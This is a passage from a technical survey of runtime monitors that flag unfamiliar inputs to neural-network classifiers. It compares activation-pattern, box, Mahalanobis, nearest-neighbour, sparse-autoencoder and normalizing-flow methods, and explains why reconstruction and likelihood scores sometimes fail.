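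Cheng and colleagues stored the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a compact graph of yes-or-no questions. The time needed to check a pattern grows only linearly with the number of neurons, but the diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 neurons. For larger layers, they monitored only the neurons with the most influence on the class score. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes a later design that instead stores the patterns as plain arrays on a graphics processor, which compares a new pattern with all of them in parallel.

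An on/off pattern treats an activation of 0.1 the same as one of 50. A box keeps more information about the size of activations by recording each neuron's lowest and highest values over the training cases. The monitor flags any case with a value outside these ranges. This requires storing two numbers per neuron and making at most two comparisons for each.

*Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) gives a small example in which a single box covers too much. A layer has two neurons, and the four training cases correctly assigned to class 1 have activations of roughly (0.08, 0.06), (0.22, 0.16), (0.69, 0.61) and (0.79, 0.71). One box around all four runs from 0.08 to 0.79 on one axis and from 0.06 to 0.71 on the other. Most of it is empty, and it contains two cases that the network wrongly assigned to class 1, at about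 (0.29, 0.28) and (0.39, 0.38). If the builder first groups the correct cases into two clusters and draws a box around each, both errors fall outside. A new case at (0.58, 0.56), which is inside the large box but outside both small ones, now triggers an alarm.

Wu and colleagues also draw boxes around the errors. Their monitor accepts a case that lies only in a box of correct cases, reports "uncertainty" if the case also lies in a box of errors, and rejects everything else. They tested it on handwritten digits mixed with an equal number of pictures of clothing. It rejected very few of the familiar digits, but with large boxes it accepted a great many abnormal cases. It caught more of them with more and smaller boxes, though for four of the ten digits the number of clusters made no difference. Boxes can also be too small, because a box around a single training case will exclude nearly every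 new case.

On real cameras, slight changes in daylight can push a neuron just past its recorded limit if the ranges are tight. In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng (2020) accounts for such changes while building the monitor. For each training image, the method calculates bounds on the activations that could result from changing each pixel by up to Δ, and widens the box to include them. The monitor then provably never flags an input within Δ of a training image. On a laboratory race track, this cut false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125%, while the detection rate for darkness, a construction site and ice on the track stayed roughly the same. Cheng also found that some monitors with no false alarms hardly ever gave a warning.

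### Distances between activations

Ranges also don't capture how neurons vary together. Suppose two neurons each have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 over the training data, with a correlation of 0.9. The points (5.5, 5.5) and (5.5, 2.5) are both an ordinary distance of 2.1 from the mean, and both lie inside a box from 1 to 7 on each axis. But the second point is very unusual, because one neuron is high while the other is low, and the two usually rise and fall together.

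The Mahalanobis distance, used above for latent vectors, takes the correlation into account. Here D_c(a) is the distance of the activations a from the mean of class c, given the covariance matrix Σ of the activations. In the example, the diagonal entries of Σ are 1 and the others are 0.9. For (5.5, 5.5), the squared distance is (1.5² + 1.5² − 2 · 0.9 · 1.5 · 1.5)/0.19 = 2.4, so the distance is 1.5. For (5.5, 2.5), the third term is added instead of subtracted, so the squared distance is 45 and the distance is 6.7. The usual alarm score is the distance to the nearest class, min_c D_c(a).

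One method models each class's activations as an oval Gaussian cloud. On ImageNet, the 1,000 classes usually share one covariance matrix, because a matrix for 768 activations has about 295,000 distinct entries and each class has only about 1,300 training images. The real clouds may have other shapes. A normalizing flow, an invertible network that assigns a density to every point, can fit these more closely. In their tutorial, Cheng and colleagues warn against relying on the Gaussian rule that 99.7% of cases lie within three standard deviations of the mean. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance, guarantees only 89%.

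How well the Gaussian model works depends heavily on the monitored network. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) tested it on two ImageNet classifiers with the same eight sets of unfamiliar images in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Its average AUROC was 89.4% on ViT-B/16 but only 74.0% on ResNet-50. For ResNet-50, it scored 46.9% on the hardest set, slightly worse than guessing. A variant, relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data, so that features unusual for every class count for less. It averaged 89.0% on ViT-B/16 and 85.6% on ResNet-50.

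Nearest-neighbour scores avoid any assumption about shape. The monitor stores the activations of training cases and averages the distance from a new case to the K closest:

s(x) = (1/K) Σᵢ ‖a − aᵢ‖.

In the same comparison, a nearest-neighbour monitor averaged 87.4% on ViT-B/16, slightly behind both Gaussian methods, and 87.2% on ResNet-50, ahead of both. Its drawback is that it has to store 768 activations for each of the 1.28 million ImageNet training images, almost a billion numbers, and search them for each new case.

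*SENA* (Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues, 2023) keeps only part of the training data. For each class, its monitor estimates how densely the activation vectors of correctly classified cases are packed and keeps the vectors in the densest regions, up to 10% of the training set. At runtime it averages the distance from the new activations to all the vectors it kept for the predicted class. Training errors help to set the alarm threshold, but the errors it uses for "cat" are images of cats that the network labelled as something else. At runtime such images would go to another class's monitor. Wu and colleagues instead use images of other animals wrongly labelled as cats, which seem closer to what the cat monitor has to detect.

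SENA's tests scored each monitor on whether it caught wrong predictions. In 16 tests with new classes, SENA did best in eight and an earlier box monitor with clustering in the other eight. Three scores computed from the output alone did worse than the box monitor in every test, though one of them, energy, beat SENA in one test and tied with it in another. On CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, the correlation between alarms and errors was 0.41 for the box monitor, 0.38 for SENA and 0.27 for the top softmax probability. The output scores used thresholds chosen on the training images, where the network makes few mistakes, which may explain part of the gap.

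### Breaking activations into components

Gaussians and nearest neighbours treat an activation vector as a single point. A sparse auto-encoder breaks it down into components that recur across many images. Its latent vector is usually longer than its input, but only a few latent units may be active at a time, which keeps it from simply copying what it receives. In the top-k version, the encoder computes a value for every unit, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero:

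z = TopK(W a + b), â = V z + d.

The rebuilt activations â are a constant plus a weighted sum of k columns of the matrix V. Training adjusts W, V, b and d to reduce the squared error ‖a − â‖². Each image can use only k columns, so columns for common patterns help reduce the error. People can sometimes recognise such a pattern as a colour, a texture or a kind of object. Researchers had already used sparse auto-encoders widely to interpret language models.

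In *Sparsity as a Key*, Oh, Shin and Kim (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the [CLS] token of ViT-B/16. It turns 768 activations into 7,680 latent units, of which 128 are active for each image. Training took about 17 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. For each ImageNet class, they averaged the latent vectors of the training images and found that the most active units of different classes hardly overlapped.

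The network labelled some photographs from iNaturalist "plant pot", although iNaturalist contains no ImageNet classes in this benchmark. These images activated the typical units for plant pots and almost none of those for rose hips. Unfamiliar images thus resembled the predicted class but activated its typical units more weakly and more evenly than real members of the class did.

The alarm score by Oh and colleagues measures the difference in evenness. It takes the 15% of units that are most active on average for the predicted class, rescales their values to add up to one, and computes the KL divergence from the class profile. If a class has three such units with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, an image with shares of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10 scores 0.006, and one that activates all three equally scores 0.24. Rescaling removes the overall strength of the activations, so the score ignores weak activation,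 one of the two signs they had found.

On five sets of unfamiliar images, this score had an average FPR95 of 41.0%, against 43.4% for relative Mahalanobis distance, but its AUROC was slightly lower, at 87.3% against 87.6%. With a different transformer, Swin, it did worse on both measures, with an FPR95 of 44.0% against 41.4% and an AUROC of 86.0% against 88.4%. Oh and colleagues also tuned the number of active units and the 15% share with detection performance in mind, which may have slightly inflated their results. One sparse auto-encoder on the final layer performs about as well as a well-chosen Gaussian.

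### One auto-encoder per layer

Karmacharya and colleagues apply the idea to four layers at once. Their monitor, SAID, has a separate top-k sparse auto-encoder for each layer. They train these on the classifier's activations on the ImageNet-1K training set, about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and leave the classifier unchanged. After training, they discard the decoders. For every class c and layer l, they store the mean latent vector μ_{c,l} of all training images in that class, including those the network misclassifies.

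A new image passes through the classifier, which predicts a class ĉ. At each monitored layer, the encoder turns the activations into a latent vector z_l, and SAID computes its cosine similarity to the mean for the predicted class:

s_l(x) = (z_l · μ_{ĉ,l}) / (‖z_l‖ ‖μ_{ĉ,l}‖).

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. If the class mean is (4, 3, 0, 0), a latent vector of (8, 6, 0, 0) has a similarity of 1, because the same units are active in the same proportions. A latent vector of (4, 0, 3, 0) shares only one active unit with the mean and has a similarity of 0.64. One of (0, 0, 5, 0) shares none and has a similarity of 0. SAID averages the similarities over the layers and raises an alarm if the result is below a threshold. Averaging dilutes a strong deviation in a single layer. For example, an image with a similarity of 0.9 in three layers and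 0.3 in the fourth averages 0.75. Karmacharya and colleagues also tried the lowest similarity and several sets of weights. Some of these did better for one kind of shift, but the plain average worked well for both kinds and didn't require guessing which layer would matter.

The auto-encoders for ViT-B/16 have 2,048 latent units, with 128 active in the two earlier layers and 384 in the two later ones. The codes for the later layers are only loosely sparse, since 384 is half the width of the transformer. Detection improved with more active units until it levelled off at about 448, so very sparse codes seem to lose information that the monitor needs. The auto-encoders for ResNet-50 have 1,024 latent units, with 64 or 96 active.

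Karmacharya and colleagues compared SAID with seven other monitors that leave the classifier unchanged, including the Mahalanobis distance, its relative variant and nearest neighbours. Two others, energy and the highest class score, use only the classifier's output. ViM combines the output scores with the part of the activations that falls outside their main directions of variation. SHE compares the last hidden layer's activations with their average for the predicted class, much as SAID does but without an auto-encoder.

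On ViT-B/16, SAID had the best averages under semantic shift, with an AUROC of 92.4% and an FPR95 of 26.4%. The Mahalanobis distance had the next best AUROC, 89.4%, with an FPR95 of 35.2%, and SHE had the next best FPR95, 33.9%. On ResNet-50, SAID and ViM differed little. SAID had a higher AUROC (89.6% against 89.3%) but a worse FPR95 (30.5% against 29.3%).

The averages hide a clear pattern in the results for ViT-B/16. The table gives the AUROC for each set of unfamiliar images.

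| Unfamiliar images | SAID | Best other monitor |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard (classes close to ImageNet's) | 72.6% | 72.6% (relative Mahalanobis) |
| NINCO (checked to contain no ImageNet classes) | 87.3% | 87.2% (relative Mahalanobis) |
| iNaturalist (nature photographs) | 96.4% | 97.2% (ViM) |
| OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | 92.9% | 92.4% (ViM) |
| Textures | 95.3% | 92.5% (SHE) |
| COVID (medical images) | 98.1% | 96.1% (ViM) |
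| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 98.2% | 95.0% (nearest neighbours) |
| MNIST (digits) | 98.6% | 94.7% (nearest neighbours) |

SAID matches the best of the older methods on ordinary photographs of new kinds of objects. Its lead comes from surfaces, scans and small grey pictures, which look different from photographs of objects at a glance. On ResNet-50, it was clearly behind on the two hardest sets, with 64.3% on SSB-Hard against 72.5% for the method that uses the highest class score, and 78.4% on NINCO against 81.9% for relative Mahalanobis distance. An engineer worried about unknown objects that look much like known ones would gain little from SAID.

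SAID also had the highest average AUROC under covariate shift on both networks, with a larger margin on ViT-B/16. These tests used ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and weather effects to photographs; ImageNet-ES, which varies the lighting and camera settings; and ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes. They measure whether SAID flags altered images as unfamiliar, but the classifier may still label many of those images correctly, so good detection could also mean many unnecessary alarms.

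### What the earlier layers contribute

Using several layers gave a higher AUROC than using the last layer alone on every dataset. Textures and ImageNet-C were easiest to detect in earlier layers, and NINCO and ImageNet-R in the last. In two-dimensional plots of the latent vectors, corrupted images formed separate clusters by type of corruption at layers 4 and 7 but mostly overlapped with normal images at the last layer. This fits what classifiers learn to do, since a network that labels a noisy photograph of a dog correctly has to remove the effect of the noise before the output, which also removes the evidence that the image was unusual. A new kind of animal may have ordinary edges and fur, so it looks unusual only once the network combines these features.

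The comparison with Oh and colleagues also suggests that using more layers helps. Both groups tested ViT-B/16 on the same five sets of photographs and textures, and their results for the Mahalanobis distance agree closely. Averaged over the five sets, SAID has an AUROC of 88.9% and an FPR95 of 38.8%, against 87.3% and 41.0% for the auto-encoder on the last layer alone. The largest difference in AUROC is on textures, 95.3% against 91.1%. The methods also differ in their scores and numbers of units, so the additional layers may not explain the whole improvement.

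A monitor can use several layers without a sparse auto-encoder. When Karmacharya and colleagues added earlier layers, the nearest-neighbour monitor improved more than SAID did, with either raw activations or latent vectors, although it remained behind SAID overall. Relative Mahalanobis distance performed worse in some cases. Much of SAID's advantage may therefore come from using earlier layers with a score that still works well when they are added, rather than from sparsity.

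SAID needs less storage than a nearest-neighbour monitor. For ViT-B/16, it stores four encoders and about 8 million numbers for the class means, while a full set of activations takes almost a billion numbers for a single layer. Karmacharya and colleagues nevertheless say that the resources needed to train an auto-encoder for each layer could be a barrier for very large models or limited hardware. They trained theirs on data-centre processors using 40 gigabytes of memory. Oh and colleagues needed 17 minutes, which suggests that the demands are modest for a classifier of this size, at least with one vector per image.

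### Labels for a human reader

Unlike a large Mahalanobis distance, the latent units of a sparse auto-encoder may give an operator a hint of what is wrong with an image. For each unit, Karmacharya and colleagues collected the training images that activate it most strongly and had GPT-5.5, which processes both images and text, describe what they have in common. Their prompt included sample descriptions such as "spiders on a spider web" and "vibrant yellow and orange colors". The descriptions are not used to compute the alarm score, but when SAID raises an alarm, a person can read those of the most active units at each layer and compare them with the image.

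Karmacharya and colleagues took 200 familiar images, 200 with semantic shift and 200 with covariate shift, and had GPT-5.5 judge whether the labels of the active units fitted each image. The labels fitted familiar images more often than either kind of unfamiliar image, and the gap was larger in later layers. If a photograph without a dog activates units labelled "dog", the operator learns something about the mistake. However, a mismatch in a late layer may result from a difference in an earlier one.

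The evidence that such labels reflect real features is mixed. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) concludes from a broad set of image tasks that the units of sparse auto-encoders are meaningful. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) point to a growing number of negative results on practical tasks and argue that researchers should compare trained auto-encoders with random ones. This comparison would be useful for SAID too, because a random projection of the activations might also give each class a recognisable pattern. In SAID's own test, the same model wrote the labels and judged them, and it was told to reject a label only if it clearly did not fit. No one has yet tested whether the labels help a person decide faster or more accurately how to respond to an alarm.

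## Why do reconstruction and likelihood scores sometimes pass unfamiliar inputs?

Monitors based on reconstruction or density rely on unfamiliar inputs scoring worse than familiar ones, which training does not guarantee. An auto-encoder learns only to reduce its error on normal inputs, so its error on other inputs depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. A density model is more constrained, because its total probability must be one, but it can still give a high density to some inputs unlike any in its training data.

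### Perfect reconstruction far from the data

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, prove that a linear auto-encoder rebuilds some points perfectly at any distance from its training data. In a linear auto-encoder, the encoder and decoder are each a single matrix multiplication. Suppose the data have a mean of zero, and let V be the matrix whose k columns are the k directions in which the data vary most, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. A fully trained linear auto-encoder with k latent numbers encodes x as z = AVᵀx and decodes z as x̂ = VA⁻¹z, for some invertible matrix A. The two A matrices cancel, which leaves

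x̂ = VVᵀx.

This formula projects x onto the plane spanned by the columns of V. Every point on that plane can be written as a = Vc for some vector c. Because the columns have length 1 and are at right angles, VᵀV is the identity matrix, so

â = VVᵀVc = Vc = a.

The error is zero for every c. Since c can have any length, a can lie on the plane arbitrarily far from every training point. If the mean is not zero, the same argument applies to a plane through the mean.

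Bouman and Heskes give an example in which the normal data lie on a diagonal line between (0, 0) and (1, 1). The point (1000, 1000), far away on the same line, has a reconstruction error of exactly zero. A slightly noisy but ordinary point such as (0.6, 0.4) is reconstructed as (0.5, 0.5), with an error of 0.14, so the monitor ranks it as more abnormal than (1000, 1000).

Most auto-encoders are non-linear, but many use ReLU units, which set negative sums to zero. Far enough from the data, moving further out no longer switches any unit on or off, so the network behaves like a linear one. Bouman and Heskes trained small auto-encoders with one latent number on two-dimensional data and mapped the reconstruction error over the surrounding area. For a single round cloud of 100 points, a ReLU network had a zone of almost perfect reconstruction well outside the cloud, with lower errors than in much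 of the cloud itself. For points along a curve, the zones were even larger. Sigmoid units, which level off for large inputs, prevented this extrapolation. When the data formed two separate clouds, however, both kinds of network accurately reconstructed some points in the empty space between them.

The image experiments used handwritten digits and a convolutional auto-encoder with a two-dimensional latent space. Bouman and Heskes decoded points from across this space into images, then passed the images back through the auto-encoder to measure their reconstruction errors. After training on the digits 4, 5 and 7, they found an image outside the range of the training data that shared some strokes with those digits but resembled none of them. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. With 0 and 1 as the normal digits, a mixture of the two had an error of 0.022,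 compared with at least 1.61 for real digits.

These images came from a deliberate search of the decoder's own outputs, so the experiment does not measure how often a naturally occurring anomaly would pass. With two latent numbers, the auto-encoder also rebuilt ordinary digits poorly, which widened the gap. The problem did not appear with every random seed or choice of digits, and some zones vanished after one pass through the training data and returned after the next. Testing on a few known anomalies therefore cannot easily rule out the problem. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching the latent space for such images before relying on an auto-encoder, using gradient-based optimisation if there are too many latent numbers for a grid.

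Denouden and colleagues added a latent distance to the reconstruction error, which catches points like (1000, 1000). This helps less with the mixture of 0 and 1, because that image lies where the two classes meet in the latent space. If a monitor measures distance from a single overall mean, a point between two classes may be closer to that mean than most real digits are.

Other methods limit what the auto-encoder can reconstruct. In 2019, Gong and colleagues added a memory module, so that the decoder works from stored patterns of normal data. According to Bouman and Heskes, this can reduce unwanted reconstruction, but it also makes the auto-encoder much worse at reconstructing normal inputs and complicates training. In 2021, Yoon and colleagues turned the reconstruction error into a probability model, in which a lower error means a higher density. Since the total probability is fixed, the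 model cannot have a low error everywhere. This addresses the cause more directly, but it also makes the auto-encoder a likelihood model, and likelihood scores sometimes pass unfamiliar inputs too.

### Normalizing flows and flow matching

A normalizing flow is an invertible network f that turns an input x into a latent vector z = f(x) of the same length. Training adjusts f so that the latent vectors of normal inputs follow a standard normal distribution. The density of an input then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

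log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det(∂f/∂x)|.

The first term is the log density of the latent vector under the standard normal distribution. The second corrects for how much f stretches or shrinks the space around x. Suppose a sensor's readings are normally distributed with mean 10 and standard deviation 3. The flow f(x) = (x − 10)/3 makes them standard normal, and its derivative is 1/3 everywhere. A reading of 10 has a density of 0.399/3 = 0.133, and a reading of 16 has a density of 0.054/3 = 0.018. Training raises the average log density of the training data, and the monitor raises an alarm when an input's log density is low.

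For images, f has to be flexible, easy to invert and quick to differentiate. Many flows use coupling layers, which split a vector into two parts, h_a and h_b. A coupling layer leaves h_a unchanged and replaces h_b with s(h_a) · h_b + t(h_a). A network computes the scale s and the shift t. To invert the layer, the program recomputes s and t from h_a, subtracts t and divides by s. The second term in the formula is the sum of the logarithms of the scales.

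A continuous normalizing flow replaces the stack of layers with gradual movement. A network v gives a velocity for every position and time, and a point moves according to dx/dt = v(x, t), from noise at t = 0 to data at t = 1. The log density becomes

log p(x) = log p_z(z) − ∫₀¹ Tr(∂v/∂x) dt,

where the trace measures how fast nearby points spread apart along the path. Spreading lowers the density.

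Flow matching is an efficient way to train such a network. For each step, the training program draws a noise vector z, a training input x and a time t between 0 and 1. It takes the point x_t = (1 − t)z + tx on the straight line between noise and data, where the velocity is x − z, and reduces the loss

‖v(x_t, t) − (x − z)‖².

In one dimension, if the noise is z = −1, the data point is x = 3 and t = 0.25, the point on the path is at 0 and the target velocity is 4. Different pairs of noise and data can pass through the same point in different directions, so the network learns an average velocity there and its paths may curve. To score a new input, the monitor follows the velocities backwards from t = 1 to t = 0 to obtain the input's latent vector. Some failure scores for robots build on the same method.

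### The likelihood paradox

Flows looked like a good basis for monitors because they compute an input's likelihood (the density the model assigns to it) exactly, whereas a variational auto-encoder gives only a lower bound. But in 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues reported that a flow trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave most images from SVHN, a collection of house numbers from Google Street View, a higher likelihood than it gave CIFAR-10 photographs. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, cite an AUROC of 6.4% for one well-known flow on these two datasets, which means that if one image is drawn at random from each, the house number has the higher likelihood about 94% of the time.

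Newer training methods have not removed the problem. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) reports an AUROC of 10.5% for the same pair, using a flow trained on CIFAR-10 by flow matching, but a flow trained on house numbers detected CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of 98.0%. The problem also occurs in speech. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a mispronounced vowel in "cat" got a higher likelihood than the correct one.

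Reversing the score would raise an AUROC of 10% to 90%, but it would also accept nearly all photographs with added random noise, which the same CIFAR-10 flow detected almost perfectly with the original score.

### Simple images

Likelihood depends heavily on how simple an image is. Serrà and colleagues showed in 2020 that images which compress to a small file tend to get high likelihoods, and house numbers are smoother and plainer than most photographs. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, explain the effect with a formula that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem published in 2022. If P is the distribution of normal inputs, Q the distribution of unfamiliar ones and p the model, then

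E_P[log p(x)] − E_Q[log p(x)] = KL(Q ‖ p) − KL(P ‖ p) + H(Q) − H(P).

The left-hand side is how much higher the log likelihood of normal inputs is, on average, than that of unfamiliar ones. It must be positive for the monitor to work. The entropy H measures how spread out a distribution is. The first term on the right helps the monitor because it grows as Q departs from the model. But if normal inputs vary much more than unfamiliar ones, the entropy terms can outweigh it.

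Suppose each pixel value follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in normal images and 0.1 in unfamiliar ones. For a perfect model, KL(P ‖ p) is zero. KL(Q ‖ p) is 1.81 per pixel value, and the entropy of Q minus that of P is −2.30, so the average log-likelihood of normal images is about 0.50 lower per value. A small colour image has 3,072 values, and if they were independent, the total difference would be about 1,520. Kim and colleagues extend this argument to show how more dimensions can make the reversal worse.

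Kim and Yoon tested the explanation by adding random noise to the house-number images but not to the CIFAR-10 photographs. The noise made the images less simple without adding information about what they contained. The AUROC rose steadily as the noise got stronger, and was close to 100% once the noise's standard deviation passed about 0.01.

One remedy is to correct the likelihood for the image's compressed file size. In Kim and Yoon's comparison, this raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 and house numbers from 2.6% to 79.4%, but lowered it from 97.9% to 34.1% when handwritten digits were the normal data and pictures of clothing were the unfamiliar data. A likelihood ratio, which compares the flow with a second model of general background statistics, also did well on the first pair (85.1%) and poorly on the second (8.7%).

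Kim and Yoon's own method adds more noise to inputs that are less similar to normal images, then computes the likelihood with the flow. To measure similarity, a pre-trained image classifier turns the input into an embedding, and the monitor finds the most similar embedding of a normal image. The method reached 99.2% on CIFAR-10 and house numbers, but the similarity score alone reached 99.5%, and giving the flow only the noise, without the image, reached 99.4%. The flow was therefore mostly measuring the strength of the noise, which the monitor had already set from the similarity. In a further test with artificially weakened similarity scores, the combination outperformed similarity alone, by 82% to 76% in one case. But the normal data in that test were house numbers, for which plain likelihood already scores above 99%.

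### High density where almost no data lie

Another explanation is that a region can have high density but low probability. A region's probability is its average density multiplied by its volume, and in high dimensions the volume can matter more. The typical set, which is the region that contains almost all the probability, may therefore not include the point of highest density.

Suppose a vector z contains 32 independent numbers from a standard normal distribution. The square of each number averages 1, so the squared length of the vector averages 32, with a standard deviation of 8. About 96% of vectors have a squared length between 16 and 48. The density is proportional to exp(−‖z‖²/2), so it is highest at the origin, where it is e¹⁶ (almost nine million) times the density at a point with a squared length of 32. Yet only about one vector in 200,000 has a squared length below 8. A monitor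 that flags only low density would therefore rate the origin as the least unusual point.

The simple images in the pixel example do this because their small values put them close to the origin. Researchers disagree about whether the same thing happens in real flows. Bomatter and colleagues note that Zhang and colleagues challenged this explanation in 2021 and blamed errors in the estimated density instead. The pixel example shows that even a perfect density can fail, but it doesn't show that this is the main cause of failures in practice.

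A typicality test raises an alarm when the likelihood is unusually low or unusually high. Under a 32-dimensional standard Gaussian, this catches the origin, where the density is highest, but the test still reduces each input to one number. A vector of thirty-two 1s has a squared length of 32, which is the average for this distribution, so a test based on length or density accepts it, even though 32 random draws would practically never all be equal.

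Bomatter and colleagues published a goodness-of-fit test for this kind of failure in May 2026. If an input is normal and the flow is accurate, the numbers in its latent vector should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The latent vector of a small colour image has 3,072 numbers, enough for a statistical test on a single image. One part of the test sorts the numbers and compares their distribution with the standard normal. The other part measures the strength of the latent vector's variation at each frequency to detect patterns. For noise, the standard deviation of these strengths is about equal to their mean, and regular patterns make it larger. The monitor ranks both results against those from held-out normal images and uses the more extreme rank as its alarm score.

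The table gives the AUROC of this test and three likelihood-based scores for the same flows. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces.

| Normal data | Unfamiliar data | Likelihood | Corrected for file size | Typicality | Goodness of fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 10.5% | 78.2% | 79.0% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 49.6% | 61.5% | 42.1% | 67.1% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 72.9% | 95.4% | 98.6% |
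| SVHN | CelebA | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 72.8% | 22.4% | 68.8% | 91.0% |
| CelebA | SVHN | 17.9% | 7.7% | 65.6% | 98.6% |

Unlike the other scores, the goodness-of-fit test is never worse than guessing, and it is close to the best even where plain likelihood works well. Results for the older remedies vary between studies. For faces against house numbers, Kim and Yoon got 80.0% with the file-size correction, while Bomatter and colleagues got 7.7% with a different flow model.

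The test is still weak at telling faces from CIFAR-10 photographs. On altered versions of CIFAR-10, its average AUROC was 85%, compared with 59% for likelihood, but only 60% for changes in contrast and 64% for fog. It also gives false alarms on normal photographs with large plain backgrounds. The flow fails to turn these areas into proper noise, and their outlines remain visible in the latent vector.

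### A small fault in a large input

A likelihood sums contributions from the whole input, so a fault in a small part can go unnoticed in the total. In June 2026, Cao and colleagues studied this problem by using a speech generator to find mispronounced sounds in recordings of 78 children aged 6 to 11. Other researchers had trained the generator by flow matching on about 100,000 hours of speech. A speech recogniser first divided each recording into individual sounds. The monitor then ran the flow backwards on the whole recording but measured only the part of the movement that belonged to the sound being checked. The velocities still depended on the rest of the recording, so the flow could account for the child's voice and the background noise.

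Cao and colleagues measured how straight each path was as well as its likelihood. Flow matching trains on straight lines between noise and data, so the path of a normal input should be fairly straight, while the path of an unfamiliar one may bend. Their best score averages the cosine of the angle between the movement so far and the overall movement from start to finish. It reached an AUROC of 73.8%, against 66.8% for the likelihood of the same segment. Both figures are for relative scores, which compare a measurement under two conditions, such as different contexts. Without this comparison, straightness reached only 51.6%, hardly better than guessing, while likelihood reached 64.1%. A dedicated method based on speech recognition reached 91.5%. Straightness therefore contains some information that likelihood misses, but Cao and colleagues tested it on only one task, and a monitor needs a suitable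 comparison to use it.

Cao and colleagues also found that the length of the latent vector was a poor guide to pronunciation, with an AUROC of at most 59.6%. This is compatible with the good results of the goodness-of-fit test, which examines the distribution and pattern of the latent numbers. They did not try that test on speech.

### From pixels to activations

Kirichenko and colleagues argued in 2020 that the paradox comes from the architecture of flows. Coupling layers learn how neighbouring pixels relate, which is similar in most images, but capture little of what the images show. Changing how the layers split the pixels helped somewhat. Architecture of this kind cannot be the whole explanation, because the flow that Bomatter and colleagues trained by flow matching has no coupling layers and still shows the paradox.

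How well likelihood works also depends on the type of data. Kim and colleagues tested a simple flow on 47 tabular datasets, which have far fewer dimensions than images and weaker correlations between them. Plain likelihood had an average AUROC of 85.8%, the highest of the 14 methods compared, and fell below 50% on only one dataset. This suggests fitting the density to a network's activations or embeddings instead of pixels. The flow beat the other deep-learning methods on nine of ten benchmarks of image and text embeddings. Its AUROC was 95.3% on the CIFAR-10 benchmark, but only 58.4% on the one built from house numbers and 50.1% on the one built from film reviews. The other methods also did badly on those two, so the embeddings may lack the information needed to separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

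In his bachelor's thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Adversarial Attack Detection using Normalizing Flows*, Gasimov (2026) measured what activations add to a flow-based runtime monitor. He monitored six traffic-sign classifiers, testing each on four datasets with three kinds of adversarial attack, which change pixels slightly to cause a wrong answer. One flow modelled only the pixels, another modelled the pixels together with the activations of the classifier's first convolutional layer, and none modelled activations alone.

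The results in Gasimov's thesis are mixed. Adding activations to the pixels gave a higher AUROC in 39 of the 72 comparisons, though Gasimov concludes that pixels alone work better.

| Dataset | Comparisons in which adding activations helped |
|---|---|
| LISA (American signs) | 15 of 18 |
| DFG (Slovenian signs) | 15 of 18 |
| Synset (computer-generated signs) | 9 of 18 |
| GTSRB (German signs) | 0 of 18 |

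On the German signs, the pixel flow already scored at least 97%, which left little room for improvement. Elsewhere, adding activations sometimes helped a lot. For one classifier on the Slovenian signs, under the strongest attack, it raised the AUROC from 80.1% to 97.9%, compared with 88.0% for the Mahalanobis distance.

Activations from later layers gave worse results for all six classifiers. According to Gasimov, this is because a successful attack makes the later activations resemble those of the wrong class, so they look normal. A more general drawback is the extra computing time. On the American signs, one classifier took 0.62 milliseconds per image by itself, 0.92 with the pixel flow and 10.98 with the combined flow.

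The thesis did not test unfamiliar signs or bad weather, so these results provide little evidence about either. The attacks could change every pixel by up to a tenth of its full range, and such changes resemble noise, which likelihood scores detect well anyway. The attacks were also not designed to evade the monitor. Gasimov notes that an attacker who knew about the flow could try to fool it and the classifier together.

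*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) raises a more basic objection to density scores of pixels or activations. The probability that an input is unfamiliar depends on the ratio p(x | unfamiliar)/p(x), and a model of normal data provides only the denominator. Suppose normal values have a mean of 0, unfamiliar ones have a mean of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The correct density for normal values gives −2 the same alarm score as 2, and its AUROC is 85.5%. A badly wrong model centred far below all the data gives higher alarm scores to higher values and reaches 92.1%. But it would miss unusually low values, so the better model depends on which anomalies will occur.

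The same thing happened with real activations. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to each ImageNet class in ResNet-50's activations, then gradually replaced the measured covariances with the identity matrix, which ignores how the activations vary together. As they did this, the fit to normal data got worse, but detection of unfamiliar images steadily improved.

A density model of a network's activations cannot detect an unfamiliar input if the network has discarded the features that distinguish it from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, and their activations overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%, where chance is 50%.

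## What is gained by combining information about the data with information about the model?

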